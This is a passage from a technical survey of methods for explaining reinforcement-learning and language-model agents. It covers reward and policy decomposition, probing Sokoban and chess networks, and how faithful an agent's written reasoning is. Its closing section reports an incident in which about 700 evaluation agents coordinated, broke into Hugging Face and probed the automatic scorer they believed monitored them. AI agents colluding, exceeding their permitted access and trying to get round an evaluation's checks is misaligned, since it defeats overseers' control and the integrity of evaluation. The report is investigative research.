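- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

Adding up each list gives the Q-values, and the agent still chooses the action with the highest sum.

The training target for each list comes from the list for the next state. After the drone moves down, its next four expected rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86. The program multiplies them by the discount factor, shifts them one place to the right and puts the reward just received, 0, at the front. This gives the list for "down" above. The program adds anything shifted past the end to the last number. It has to compare the predicted and target lists number by number. When Towers and colleagues compared only the sums, training didn't produce the correct lists, which is unsurprising because many different lists have the same sum.

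Some tasks last for thousands of steps, so each output can cover a group of w steps. To cover the next 30 steps, a network can use 30 outputs of one step each or 6 outputs of five steps each. With groups of two steps, the drone's lists become 0.95, 1.76, 0.81 for "down" and 0, 0, 3.26 for "up".

Towers and colleagues used each of several published Atari agents as a teacher for a new network. The new network trained for one million steps on the teacher's stored transitions and then for four million steps in the game, with a penalty for deviating from the teacher's choices. Training took about seven hours on one graphics processor and ran about 10% slower than for an ordinary deep Q-network.

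| Game | Original agent's score | Retrained agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The retrained scores come from one run with N = 25, so the small gains may be due to chance or the extra training. Across three runs per setting, scores approached the teacher's regardless of N and w, and the new Q-values came close to the originals.

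In a frame from Space Invaders, the retrained agent predicted rewards about every eight or nine steps, which fits how fast it can shoot aliens. Training limits each reward in this game to 0 or 1, so an expected reward of 0.9 at a given step, before discounting, is also an estimated 90% chance of a reward at that step. The agent predicted the next two rewards, at 6 and 15 steps, with high confidence and spread the later ones over several steps. In the submarine game Seaquest, it predicted an earlier reward for firing than for waiting, but the two forecasts were the same after that reward, so the choice mainly affected the reward's timing.

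The outputs can also be combined with saliency maps. In one Breakout frame, the map for the reward at the next step was brightest around the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. This makes sense, but like other readings of saliency maps, it remains a hypothesis until someone tests it by moving the ball and the bricks.

The lists don't identify what earns a reward, so a coin and anything else worth 1 point look the same. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) uses a language model to turn the numbers into a written summary for people without technical training. The language model can be given facts about the game and the current screen, but the reward forecast gives it no evidence about which objects the agent expects to collect.

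### Outcomes at each step for a fixed policy

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) fill this gap with temporal policy decomposition, which predicts a chosen outcome at each future step while the policy stays fixed. Let f(s, a) measure the outcome of interest, for example 1 if the drone picks up a chest and 0 otherwise. The expected outcome h steps from now is

E₀(s, a) = f(s, a)

E_h(s, a) = the average of E_{h−1}(s′, π(s′)) over the possible next states s′

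For the chest, E₀ is 1 in the square where the drone picks it up. E₁ is therefore 1 in the square before that, and continuing back to the start, E₄ is 1 for going up. The same calculation can also predict coins, the drone's position or the energy it uses. Each prediction depends only on the previous one, so a program can learn them in order from logged transitions.

The methods divide the drone's two values like this:

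| Division | Going down | Going up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 3.26 |
| By source | coins 3.52, chest 0 | coins 0, chest 3.26 |
| By time step | 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 |
| By outcome and time step | a coin at each of steps 1 to 4 | a chest at step 4 |

The agent needs no retraining because the policy is fixed. However, the predictions come from a separate model and describe what the policy leads to in the environment that produced the transitions. Like simulation results, they can differ from what the agent's own Q-values imply. The log also has to contain the alternative action. If the drone never went up in the logged episodes, the model has no data on what would happen if it did.

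Forecasting the outcome or reward at each step separately also doesn't show which outcomes occur together. Suppose wind gives the drone a 50% chance of getting each of the four coins. If the wind affects each coin independently, the drone gets none about 6% of the time. If a single gust determines whether it gets all four or none, it gets none 50% of the time. The forecast is 0.5 at every step in both cases, so someone concerned about total failure needs complete simulated episodes.

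A forecast for every step may also be more than people want. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 30 people watched agents play StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of the agents' behavior. Most explanations referred to a future action that depended on the current one, such as an attack that required training marines first. Based on this finding, the paper's method uses a recurrent network, which is suited to sequences, to predict that later action. It then names the action and the goal it serves, which it takes from a causal diagram of the game. In a study with 90 people, the method led to better results than two earlier kinds of explanation. This suggests including future actions among the outcomes in temporal policy decomposition and reporting only the one that the current action makes possible.

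### What would have to be different

A user who wanted the drone to go up may care less about its forecast than about how to make it go up next time. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, answer with a picture of the state in which the agent would have chosen the user's action. They work with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model (a network that predicts how the environment changes after an action) and trains its policy on the model's predictions. They add a reverse world model, trained on the same transitions in reverse order, and proceed as follows:

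1. The user names the action they wanted.
2. The forward model predicts the state that this action would have led to.
3. The reverse model takes that state and the action, and predicts what the preceding state should have looked like.
4. The program shows the predicted image next to the actual one.

For the drone, the image might show the chest only two steps away, where it would be worth 3.61, or a lower route with three coins instead of four. But the reverse model can predict only states like those in its training data. If the drone trained on a single map, every state that came before going up had the same layout, so the image would probably show nothing that the user could change. The method also doesn't check that the agent would choose the action in the predicted state, though running the policy on that state would be a simple test.

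In the user study, 70 people watched agents fail to make coffee in a game world where the recipes called for odd ingredients such as lava. They had to identify what someone had changed in the environment. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw the reverse model's images. They answered by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 6% chance of being right.

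| Change to the environment | Correct with the images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The differences were significant in all four cases. People who saw the images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long to answer.

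The researchers deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging layout so that any change would confuse it. This favoured the method because an image of what the agent expected looked much like that layout, and people could find the fault by comparing the two. No group saw a plain screenshot of the original layout, which might have helped just as much. Singh and colleagues also didn't test whether people could use the explanations to change an agent's behaviour, although that motivated the work.

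### Built-in answers and recorded episodes

*Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) trains the agent to answer questions directly. The network has a separate output module for each type of question: which states the agent can reach within a given number of steps, how to get from one place to another, which of two goals is better, and what action to take. The modules increase the parameter count by about 40%, and most answers take less than a hundredth of a second. The tests used only grid worlds without randomness, up to 32 by 32 squares.

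The correct answers for training come from the environment's rules, so the modules learn facts about the environment rather than the agent's reasons for acting. A network trained only on questions predicted sets of reachable states that overlapped with the correct ones by 99%, but it earned a return of only 0.31. Training only to act gave an overlap of 72% and a return of 0.89, while training on both gave 97% and 0.82. The first network's answers would help someone plan around the robot, but they wouldn't explain why the robot chose a particular action.

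A dataset-similarity explanation finds a past state that resembles the current one and plays a video of what the agent did next. Towers developed the method for agents that have already been trained, and it needs no features, concepts or knowledge of the task, so it may be enough when nobody planned for explanations in advance. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation, and only this one helped people identify an agent's goal clearly better than chance for every goal tested.

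The video shows real behaviour, but from a different situation. The closest recording for the drone might come from a map with coins on both routes, and the viewer cannot tell whether that difference matters. A recording from early in training may show habits that the agent has since lost. The filter that APG Gen applies to its transitions would help here, by keeping a recording only if the finished policy would take the same actions. Showing several similar states instead of one would also give the viewer some idea of how much the outcome varies.

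### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Agent retrained? | What the explanation leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Q-values and a transition model | No | What the agent learned to expect |
| Reward decomposition | Control over training, and a reward that divides into parts | Yes, or trained this way from the start | Timing, and events without reward |
| Embedded self-predictions | Control over training, and quantities that people understand | Built this way from the start | Timing, and anything not among the quantities |
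| Temporal reward decomposition | The network and its environment, ideally with stored transitions | Yes, for a few million steps | What earns each reward |
| Temporal policy decomposition | The policy and transitions that include the alternative action | No, but a separate model is trained | The agent's own value estimates |
| Reverse world model | An agent with a world model, and its training data | Reverse model trained alongside the agent | The consequences that make the action attractive |
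| Query modules | Control over training, and correct answers from the environment | Built this way from the start | The reasons for the action |
| Similar recorded episode | Stored episodes | No | How the past state differs from the current one |

An auditor who receives a finished agent and a log can start with recorded episodes and temporal policy decomposition, and add simulation if a simulator is available. A developer who can still change the training should at least keep the sources of reward separate, because this is easy to do before training and hard to add later.

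Two methods that draw on different information are often worth using together. If the drone's retrained network predicts a reward of 3.26 at step 4 but the drone receives no reward there in simulation, the developer knows which prediction is wrong and at which step, and can look for the missing chest. If the prediction and the simulation agree but the choice still looks bad, the problem is more likely in the rewards or the discount factor.

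## Reading plans out of a trained network

An auditor who has the network's weights can also look for the agent's forecast inside the network. As the network chooses an action, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. If these numbers encode where the agent will go, the auditor can learn to decode them, even if nobody recorded a belief map during training.

The main demonstration comes from an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decoded the agent's route from its activations, then edited the activations to change the route. "Plan" here means a pattern of activations that predicts and influences the agent's later moves.

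### The puzzle and the network

In this version of Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. It can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network, meaning its memory carries over from one step to the next. The memory has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each update changes a square's numbers based mainly on those of the squares around it. The network runs three rounds of updates, called ticks, before each move.

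This agent learned from 250 million transitions and then solved 97.3% of levels it hadn't seen. It was not given a model of the game, and no part of it was trained to predict the next state. Researchers already suspected that such agents plan, because the agents solve more levels when forced to stand still for a few steps before moving.

### Decoding the agent's future moves

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network. For each possible answer k, the probe has a list of weights w_k. It multiplies each activation in g by the corresponding weight and adds up the results:

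score of k = w_k · g

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never, and a probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score. To get the correct answers for training, the researchers let the agent finish each episode and looked at what it had done.

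The smallest probes receive only the 32 activations for the square in question, so they have 160 weights and little capacity to compute a route. Larger probes receive the activations for a 3-by-3 patch. The baseline probes cover the same area of the board but receive its contents (walls, boxes, targets and so on) instead of the activations.

For boxes, a probe that always answered "never" would be roughly 90% accurate but useless. The researchers therefore used macro F1, for which a perfect score is 1. For a single answer such as "left", F1 combines the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct with the share of true "left" squares it finds. Macro F1 averages this over the five answers, so the rare directions count as much as "never".

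| Prediction | Area seen | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | 1 square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | 3 × 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 1 square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 3 × 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

A wider view helps the baseline much more than it helps the other probes, which suggests that the network stores information about a square's future in its activations for that square. However, the baseline is a weak comparison, because one square doesn't show where a box will go, while the activations for that square can contain information from the whole board. Probes on earlier versions of the agent show that scores rose during training, mostly near the beginning, so the network's structure alone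 doesn't explain them.

### How the plan forms

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Many plans contained mistakes, mainly about how the agent would walk between pushes, but the network almost always corrected them in later ticks.

In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side it needed to push from next. Over the following ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that worked. In other levels, two boxes initially had the same target, and then one of them switched to a different target. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until they met.

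The researchers picked these examples from levels they had designed to make plans easy to see. Two broader tests support this account. When they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. They also built levels in which the obvious first push would seal off a corridor that had another box at its far end. If the plan grows backward from that box, the agent should need more time when the corridor is longer. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

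### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

A probe can accurately decode information that the agent never uses. Suppose the drone's network stores the positions of the coins. A probe could learn that the drone goes to the coins and use their positions to predict its route, even though the network contains no route. To rule this out, researchers have to change the decoded information and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

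Bush and colleagues did this with the probe's own weights. To make the network represent answer k at a square, they added w_k to the activations there:

g′ = g + w_k

In an invented example, a square has two activations, g = (0.5, 1), and a probe has the weights (2, 0) for "right" and (0, 2) for "never". The scores are 1 and 2, so the probe predicts "never". Adding the weights for "right" to g gives g′ = (2.5, 1). The scores are now 5 and 2, so the probe predicts "right".

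The edit raises the score for "right" by construction, so a new prediction at the edited square proves nothing. Evidence has to come from the agent's moves and from unedited squares.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route at every step, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent or box had started along it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar overall size.

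| Layer edited | Long path, probe weights | Long path, random weights | Long box route, probe weights | Long box route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the published examples, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, although the researchers had edited only its first square. Random weights often worked too, with results that varied widely between the five sets. This is probably because some disturbances turn the agent away from the short route regardless of what they encode. The 56% success rate is therefore less impressive than it would seem without this comparison.

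Edits could also improve the agent's play. Adding the correct direction at the entrance let it solve corridor levels from a set of 200 that it never solved without extra time. The choice of layer mattered. At layer 2, editing the agent's own path worked well, but editing the box's path did no better than using random weights, even though probes decode box movements best at that layer. A single failed edit is therefore weak evidence that an agent ignores the information.

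### Reading the plan without a probe

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies another network of the same design and finds that much of the plan can be read directly. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each storing one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number means that the agent or a box will move in a certain direction from that square. Stopping these 59 channels from carrying information between steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

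Taufeeque and colleagues also compared ways of forcing the agent to make a different move. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, and using a probe of box movements worked 82.5% of the time. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the gap to the probes also giving weight to channels that only happen to vary with the plan, which help with prediction but don't steer the agent when edited.

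The network's weights show how it builds a plan. Some connections copy a high number to the next square in the same direction, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes remain, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. These findings confirm the search from both ends that Bush and colleagues had inferred from examples.

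The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route's two ends meet sooner. Although each step reduces its reward, the agent doesn't compare the routes' lengths, which the plan channels don't record. The researchers used the agent's preference for whichever route connects first to make it take the longer of two routes.

### Look-ahead in chess, and plans the network overrides

Earlier evidence came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose policy network can choose a move without a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict the move the network would play after its opponent's reply. The probe was right 92% of the time in puzzles with a single best line of play.

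To test whether the network used this information, Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered board. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the later move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role lowered them by only 0.55. The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

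Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles the same network gets wrong. They passed the activations of intermediate layers through the network's output stage to see which move each layer favoured. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the network output a different one. The later moves of the winning line were still decodable and affected the output. However, the last layers increasingly favoured safe play, and steering the network against that preference recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

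Anyone who decoded the winning line in these puzzles and reported it as Leela's plan would have been wrong about Leela's next move. Checking that the decoded plan starts with the agent's actual next action would catch this error.

### Guessing what to look for

Probing requires access to the activations, recorded episodes to supply the correct answers, and a good guess about what the network represents. Bush and colleagues also tested a guess many people would make first, that the agent stores a list of actions such as "left, left, up". Probes given a whole layer's activations predicted the action one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes given the board. Someone who had tried only this might have concluded that the agent doesn't plan.

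A guess about how an agent represents its plans can be right for one game and wrong for another. In Mini PacMan, probing gave little evidence that a DRC agent represented its next step onto each square. Probes limited to the next 16 steps did better, but their scores were still fairly low. The agent seemed to plan as far as a particular pill or ghost, so a fixed number of steps only roughly matched how far ahead it planned.

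Even a successful probe can miss part of a plan. The Sokoban probes predict only the next push from each square, so they aren't designed to show a second box later crossing the same square in a different direction. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network uses separate channels for later moves in these cases.

An experiment with AI systems acting as researchers shows how much the guess matters. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of language-model agents the Sokoban environment and a trained agent, and asked whether the trained agent plans. They withheld the 2025 paper, which Chung had co-written, and blocked web access. They counted how many of the paper's 11 findings each system reported with its own evidence.

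The Station system recovered 8.33 on average. It was better at decoding future moves than at changing them, and it failed to find the search from either end. Two other systems recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings. Based on their records, poor early choices of what to probe for seem to have limited them. Station partially replicated the original results, although its language models may have been trained on the original paper.

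A linear probe misses information that the network stores in a more complicated form. A more powerful probe can decode such forms, but it may also be able to work out the route itself from the layout of the board, which makes it even more important to check its results by editing the activations. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) recommends checking that an edit leaves unrelated information intact, and comparing it with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) applies the same probing and editing to networks that plan delivery routes.

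### Compared with a record made during training

The Sokoban results are a counterexample to Yau and colleagues' broad claim that nobody can recover an agent's expected outcomes after training. That claim was based on cases where two routes are equally good, and the results include such a case. In one level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues saw both in the activations at the first tick, then saw one suppress the other over the next two steps.

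A decoded plan contains less information than a belief map. It gives one direction per square, without probabilities or discounted visits, so researchers cannot multiply it by the rewards and check the total against a Q-value. It also shows only the route the agent is preparing to take, not what the agent expects from the actions it rejects. Researchers can decode a plan only if the network happened to learn to make one. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a network without memory, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Sokoban's grid suits both the DRC's design and the probes they use.

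The choice of episodes also matters because a probe's training labels come from what happened in them. A probe trained in a changed environment may learn to predict the new outcomes and hide the agent's outdated expectations. To find out whether the drone still expects its missing chest, an auditor should train the probe on episodes from before the chest disappeared and apply it to later ones. Bush and colleagues did something similar when they removed a wall partway through a level to open a shorter route. In some levels the decoded plan switched to the new route, but in others it kept the old detour. So a developer who doesn't record belief maps should at least save some episodes from the training environment along with the final weights.

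## Explaining agents built on language models

A language-model agent works on a task by writing text. A program carries out some of that text as tool calls, such as opening a web page or running code, and adds the results to the text. The model then continues from there. The agent's state is all the text so far. It can be millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes) and rarely repeats, so nobody can store a Q-value for every state or list every possible action. These agents also write out reasons, usually before they act.

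Agents built on language models often have no value function either. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, does not use one. It runs the agent several times on the same task and calculates each episode's advantage as its total reward minus the group's average. Training then makes the actions in above-average episodes more likely.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained this way to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. Its reward included 1 point for each supply centre gained and 0.02 for each message sent. Suppose one episode gains two centres and sends 60 messages, for 3.2 points, while its group averages 2.5 centres and 20 messages, for 2.9. The episode's advantage is 0.3, which splits by source, as in reward decomposition, into −0.5 for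 centres and +0.8 for messages. Training would therefore encourage an episode that gained fewer centres than average because the agent sent more messages. The split is exact and needs no extra training, but it only explains why training favoured an episode, not what the agent expected from any one action.

APG Gen, HIGHLIGHTS and VIPER all need values for individual states or actions, so applying them to an agent that lacks these values requires a substitute. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used two. In a small grid puzzle, they computed the exact Q-value of each action under the best possible continuation. In a programming task, they scored each step by the share of tests the code passed. Both measure how good an action is, which can differ from how good the agent expects it to be.

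They found that reinforcement learning hardly improved ordinary steps. Given the same state, the trained model chose a better action than the original only 42.8% of the time in the puzzle and 46.8% in the programming task. Just after a planted mistake, it did so 65.7% and 67.3% of the time. A summary of such an agent should therefore include episodes in which something goes wrong, or it will miss most of what training changed.

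### Inferring a strategy from logged steps

Policy graphs need no value function, but they do need predicates, and writing predicates for free text is hard. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, give this job to a language model. They tested the method on an agent that looks for security weaknesses in 12 deliberately vulnerable practice machines:

1. Run the agent 20 times on one machine and log every action and its result.
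2. Have a language model propose categories for the actions and results, then merge categories that mean the same thing.
3. Have the model label each logged step with one action category and one result category.
4. Arrange the 20 labelled sequences in a tree and merge branches that continue in similar ways, using an existing algorithm called Alergia. The result is a Markov chain.

The last step avoids a fault of ordinary policy graphs, which put all steps with the same description in one node. In the four-item factory, an agent that starts with nothing makes item 4 twice, followed by item 3 the first time and item 1 the second. Given enough runs, Alergia would put the two steps in separate nodes because different steps follow them. Topin and Veloso used state values to avoid comparing futures directly.

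On one machine, the chain showed that after finding the weakness it needed, the agent used it immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that the chain doesn't show why. The 30% is also imprecise. If each run reached that point once, 30% is six of 20 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

Full chains can be too large to read, so the researchers shortened them. They cut one chain from 57 nodes to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success, which left out the agent's failures. They cut another from 41 nodes to 7 by dropping the less likely arrows and merging each loop into a single node. This second chain still shows one step that mattered for success, but the same step also appears inside a merged node that consists mainly of exploration, where a reader could overlook it.

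They tested the chains by using them to guide two smaller models, with 60 attempts per setting:

| Guidance from the chain | Success, 8-billion-parameter model | Success, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| The most common successful path | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| One suggested step at a time | 28.3% | 38.3% |

The chains clearly contain useful information about the task, but the step-by-step version also detected repetition and dead ends, which may account for part of the gain. As with VIPER's trees, success at the task doesn't show that a model describes the agent correctly. Holding back a few runs and measuring how well the chain predicts them would be a more direct test. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan a user study but haven't run one.

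### Finding what changed over thousands of episodes

ATLAS describes an agent at one point in time. Yan and colleagues studied how behaviour changes during training, which few explanation methods address. They collected 6,400 Diplomacy games from two training runs and analysed a sample of 900 from the run in which the model improved.

In the first of two methods for finding changes, a language model summarised each game, cutting it from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, and then summarised those summaries for each batch of training. A stronger model read the batch summaries and proposed hypotheses about what had changed.

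Yan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They ran the text of the games through a separate model, Gemma 3, and checked which of the autoencoder's 262,000 features became more or less common in the agent's text as training went on. The features therefore describe the agent's text rather than its internal activations. Many were uninformative alone, so a language model was used to group similar ones.

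Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated the hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers then tested whether each hypothesis was useful by giving a language model two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and having it pick the earlier one with and without the hypothesis.

| Source of hypothesis | Rated helpful | Rated easy to apply | Significantly improved the judgement |
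|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |

The developers liked the summary-based hypotheses best, but these did worst in the test. The test probably exaggerates how much worse they are, because its excerpts were only 250 tokens long. A reader can spot the agent correcting itself in mid-thought in an excerpt of that length, which was the subject of one of the most useful hypotheses, but can't see a strategy that unfolds over a whole game. Still, a second user study also found that hypotheses people considered interesting could harm their understanding.

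Adding selected hypotheses to an untrained agent's instructions raised its game score by 14.2%. But only one training run succeeded, so nobody can tell which changes would appear again if the training were repeated.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

An agent often states in its reasoning what it expects an action to achieve, which is what Yau and colleagues built belief maps to record. A user can check a belief map against the Q-value but can't check written reasoning this way, so researchers have to test it in other ways. *RFEval* (2026) requires that the reasoning and the answer take the same position, and that inserting a contrary line of reasoning change the position the model takes.

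In a common test, researchers plant a hint in the question, much as Greydanus and colleagues planted hint pixels, and count how often a model that uses the hint mentions it. In a 2025 study cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned the hints they used less than 20% of the time. This result may understate how informative reasoning is on harder tasks, since a model can use a hint without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but that models sometimes keep reasoning long after settling on an answer.

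Another test measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes. Results from 2026 conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had models explain their own mistakes and odd behaviour, and the explanations did not help any of five observer models make better predictions. Further training made the explanations more specific, but they were often wrong and misled the observers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations by leading models did help with prediction across seven domains. The choice of cases may account for some of the disagreement, though people most need explanations of mistakes and odd behaviour.

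Two studies examined how agents' reasoning relates to their decisions to act. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disturbing the reasoning often changed the action, but much of this effect came from breaking the expected format. Compared with neutral filler text, the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents in a social simulation carried out the decisions they stated, but those decisions often didn't follow from their reasoning. The measured mismatch between reasoning and action also varied about tenfold depending on how a program extracted the conclusion from the text. Asking the agent to mark its decision with a fixed label avoids that problem.

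There is no general figure for how often an agent's stated reasons match its real ones. Atrey and colleagues advise treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses to test by changing the environment, and an auditor can treat an agent's written reasoning the same way.

### Looking inside the model

Sometimes an agent acts badly because it has misread its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, try to reach a goal square in a maze described in text.

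Behaviour alone left the agent's aims unclear. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of episodes, and 75% of the agent's wrong moves were towards the key. An observer could conclude that the agent wanted the key or wrongly believed it needed one.

Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to decode the agent's map of the maze from its activations. The probe classified around 70% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

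That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, which the study doesn't give. In an open maze with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are correct, so many of the agent's mistakes would count as correct moves even on an unrelated map. The agent's moves also fitted the real maze better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), which suggests that the probe introduced some of the map's errors.

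Decoding the agent's plan worked less well than in Sokoban. Just before the agent acted, a probe correctly predicted its next move 66.5% of the time. From activations recorded before the agent began to reason, the probe correctly predicted the first five moves only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Editing single layers at the probed positions had no effect on behaviour, so there is little evidence that the agent uses the information decoded there.

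In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three models to rank actions by value in a small maze and a simulated online shop. In the maze, an action's value depended on the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far. In the shop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the agent continue from there 40 times and averaging the final reward.

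| | Maze | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right, agent wrong | 34–58% of states | 40–44% of states |
| Agent right, probe wrong | 0.1–1.8% of states | 8–13% of states |

Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. A deep Q-network can't have it, because it acts on its highest Q-value. But a decoded value may have little influence on a language-model agent's choice. An explanation such as "it clicked on this product because it expected the best result" could be false even if the decoded ranking is accurate.

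The probe may also have computed the ranking from other information in the activations, since the researchers trained it on the correct values. Editing the activations along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects. A second edit, based on how activations change when the values of actions differ, shifted the agent's preferences more reliably in later layers. When the researchers used the probe to choose an action and this edit to promote it, success in the maze rose from 14% to 30% for the weakest model and from 59% to 68% for the strongest. The program also replaced moves into known walls, which may have contributed to these gains. Information about value can therefore influence these agents, but they often don't use it without help.

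Agents that work on real websites are harder still to explain. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a web agent that had to choose actions from a list, but 32.6% of the actions it chose were not on the list. A probe could partly predict these invented actions before the agent wrote anything. Editing the activations in the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, but a small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect. Editing specific components of the network corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions.

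The researchers also had trouble finding which part of the input mattered. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before, so it could still find the element in its history when they corrupted the list of actions. Methods that alter one feature at a time have the same difficulty with redundant chess pieces.

### Why did the agents break in?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to find out why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

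The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and listed the motives each expressed. They listed getting information about the scorer for 97 agents, and getting solutions or other agents' records for 89. When they had to choose one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

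The circumstances support this conclusion. The agents had already found a general way to produce the answers, but thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. They continued even though they had the answers, so by Ward and colleagues' test, getting the answers was not a sufficient reason for their actions. One coordinating agent also seemed to lose interest in the break-in when it found no link to the programs it hoped to replace.

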